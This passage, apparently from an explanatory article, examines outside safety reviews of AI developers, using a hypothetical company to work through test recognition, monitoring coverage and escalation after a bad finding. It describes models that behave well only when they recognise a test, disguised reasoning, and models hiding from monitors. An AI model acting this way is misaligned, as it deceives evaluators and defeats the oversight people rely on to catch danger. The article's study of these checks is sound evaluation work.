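Now suppose that it recognises 80 per cent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only about 20 tests tell her anything, and her chance falls to

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

She could run 500 tests to get back to 63 per cent, but if the model recognised every test, no number would be enough. She would also have no direct way to learn how many it had recognised. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate this awareness more deeply, along with disguised reasoning.

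Tests can also predict real use poorly even when models are not hiding anything. The index in METR's study of Anthropic covers tasks with clear right answers, and METR was less sure how progress on those carries over to broad, loosely defined work. METR also found employees' reports of how much AI helps them hard to interpret. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right if most of the extra work does little to improve the models, but staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

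Old tests also stop being useful. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research are saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Larkfield's biology questions would have the same problem once every new model scored 98 per cent.

These limits explain why METR gave weight to weeks of public use without a major incident when it judged Opus 4.6. A model is least likely to think it is being tested when it is in real use, but relying on this evidence is uncomfortable because people find out that a model is dangerous by being harmed. Public use also shows little about a model that a company uses only internally.

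### What reviewers can certify

No reviewer can honestly certify that Larkfield's model is safe. She can certify narrower things, some of which are quite useful.

Take the software that monitors Larkfield's internal agents. The reviewer checks the server records and finds that 85 per cent of the agents' work passes through it. She then plants 50 harmless imitations of misbehaviour at random in that work, and the software flags 45, or 90 per cent. If these imitations are a fair sample, the system as a whole would catch about

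0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

or roughly three-quarters of such misbehaviour. Larkfield can see from this that extending the monitoring to all of the agents' work would help more than perfecting the software, since the first would raise the figure to 90 per cent and the second only to 85.

The reviewer's certificate should give the date, the kinds of misbehaviour she planted, and a warning that a model trying to hide might escape detection more often. This falls far short of certifying the model as safe, but another reviewer could repeat the test and get a similar result. The estimate of monitored traffic at OpenAI is a statement of this type, and told the public more than a general assurance that the company monitors its agents closely.

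A reviewer can also judge whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion, as METR did in May. She can do this without a better test than the developer's, by noticing that the sample is small, that someone has miscounted an answer, or that the argument leaves out a danger. This judgement is less repeatable than a count of flagged cases, since two experts may disagree about how much evidence is enough. But it applies to dangers that nobody can yet measure well, where counts help little.

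Suppose, then, that the reviewer is confident in her finding and it is a bad one.

### What happens after a bad finding

Ten days before a release, Larkfield's embedded reviewer discovers that the monitoring software has never covered one group of computers, where hundreds of agents are helping to train the next model. She tells the head of safety. If he agrees, he can stop the agents that afternoon and have the gap closed within days. Most findings are probably resolved this way, and the public hears little about them.

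But he may think that the agents on those computers can't do much harm, and that stopping them would delay the release. The published terms at Anthropic and OpenAI give reviewers the right to look and to publish, but not to delay a release or stop a training run. The companies' leaders make those decisions. At Anthropic, the board usually sees a risk report only after the executives have decided. The reviewer can therefore take the matter to the board, to a regulator or to the public.

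| Route | Who hears | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation to the board | The directors | Overrule the executives, delay the release or stop the training | Directors also want the company to succeed, and can keep the matter private |
| Notice to a regulator | Officials | Investigate, and order changes where the law allows it | They may lack the power or the staff to act, and the reviewer's contract may forbid her to tell them |
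| Public report | Everyone, often after the release | Criticise the company, buy elsewhere or press for a law | It is slow, and could help an attacker if the company hasn't closed the gap |

With ten days left, the board is the best place to start, because it can act at once and its members may not know that the head of safety and the reviewer disagree. A regulator would be the better choice if the directors had approved the risk themselves, but many laws do not provide for notifying a regulator of this kind of problem. Under SB 53, for example, developers report serious incidents, and a gap in monitoring that nobody has exploited may not count as one. A public report would come too late to affect this release, but it would mainly be useful at the next one, for showing whether Larkfield had acted on the warning.

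Larkfield and the reviewer could agree on deadlines before she starts work. If the head of safety has not acted or given written reasons within two days, the reviewer goes to the board, and if the board has not answered within a week, she may tell a regulator. Without deadlines, each person can keep asking for a little more time until after the release. The agreement should also let the reviewer skip a step in an emergency, such as when agents have already left the test environment.

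The November dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows the limits of a reviewer that can only publish. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning line by July. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra wrote, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish replied that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. METR's ability to make the company answer in public had some value, but Anthropic still decided what to say and when.

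### Have outside findings changed decisions?

Outside reviews have led developers to change what they publish and to repair safeguards.

| Review | What changed | Who reported the change |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's first sabotage report (2025) | Anthropic revised the report several times | METR |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent (2025) | OpenAI improved the product's security | OpenAI |
| METR on Anthropic's monitoring (March 2026) | Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses | METR |
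| METR on Anthropic's section on automated research (May 2026) | Anthropic prepared a revised version | METR, which still found the evidence inadequate |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring (October 2026) | OpenAI fixed the weaknesses affecting safeguards in operation | OpenAI; the reviewers had not checked |

Some of these repairs may have prevented harm, but most of the improvements required little of the developer. No published account of these reviews describes an outside finding that delayed a release, stopped a training run or made a company declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

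On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes his reasons, which were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. The delay might look like a result of METR's findings because METR had published its report on the pace of research less than four weeks before the announcement.

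The dates don't support that explanation. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before METR published either of its November reports. METR had been inside the company since August, so its staff could have raised concerns privately, but neither METR nor Anthropic has said that this influenced the decision. Amodei said only that the decision was not connected with any known or suspected incidents, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. techtrenches.dev adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. An embedded reviewer could confirm both dates from internal plans, and publishing that confirmation would be easy and useful.

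Timing is one reason reviews have had little visible effect on releases. METR's reviews of risk reports mostly covered models that were already in use. Its November review appeared 113 days after the date of the models it assessed, about the usual gap between major releases. METR also tests some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5, but its summary of that work came out on launch day, after the release decision had been made.

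The effects of reviews on decisions are also hard to see from outside. Executives who expect METR to read a risk report may decide against a release before writing the report, and a developer that drops a plan because of a reviewer's private warning has little reason to announce it. The Gujarat experiment could detect changes in the plants' behaviour because it had a control group, but there is no otherwise identical company without reviewers to compare Anthropic with.

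Developers could still keep better evidence of whether reviews change their decisions. Before the reviewers report, Larkfield's chief risk officer could write down what she intends to decide about the release and why, and give a sealed copy to the board. After reading the reviewers' findings, she would record her final decision. If her intended and final decisions matched in each of ten releases, either the reviewers had found nothing important or the company had ignored their findings, and the board could read the ten reports to find out which.
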